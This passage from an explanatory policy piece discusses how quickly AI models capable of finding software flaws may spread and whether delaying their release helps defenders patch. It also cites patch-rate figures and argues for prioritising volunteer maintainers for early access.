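That advantage doesn't last long. RUSI, a British defence research institute, published a commentary arguing that systems like Mythos are likely to spread, citing rival work by OpenAI and China's 360 Digital Security Group. AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best models, and the NCSC expects that during 2027 they will reach an ability comparable to that shown in the Zero Energy results.

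Four to six months is still useful if defenders use the time to fix flaws. On the Qualys curve for 2025, owners had fixed about 79% of flaws after three months and 87% after six. A company that delays a model's release by six months could give most owners time to fix the flaws that already have updates, and makers time to find some of the others. The delay helps much less with the 9% of flaws still open after a year, or with equipment that will never receive an update.

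Restrictions can also hurt defenders, who need strong models to search their own code and test their own networks. Giving vetted security teams early access reduces this harm, but volunteer maintainers may find it harder to qualify than large companies do. An AI company that wants its delay to help defenders should give those maintainers priority for early access and help them with repairs, since attackers could steal a list of unfixed flaws and use it.
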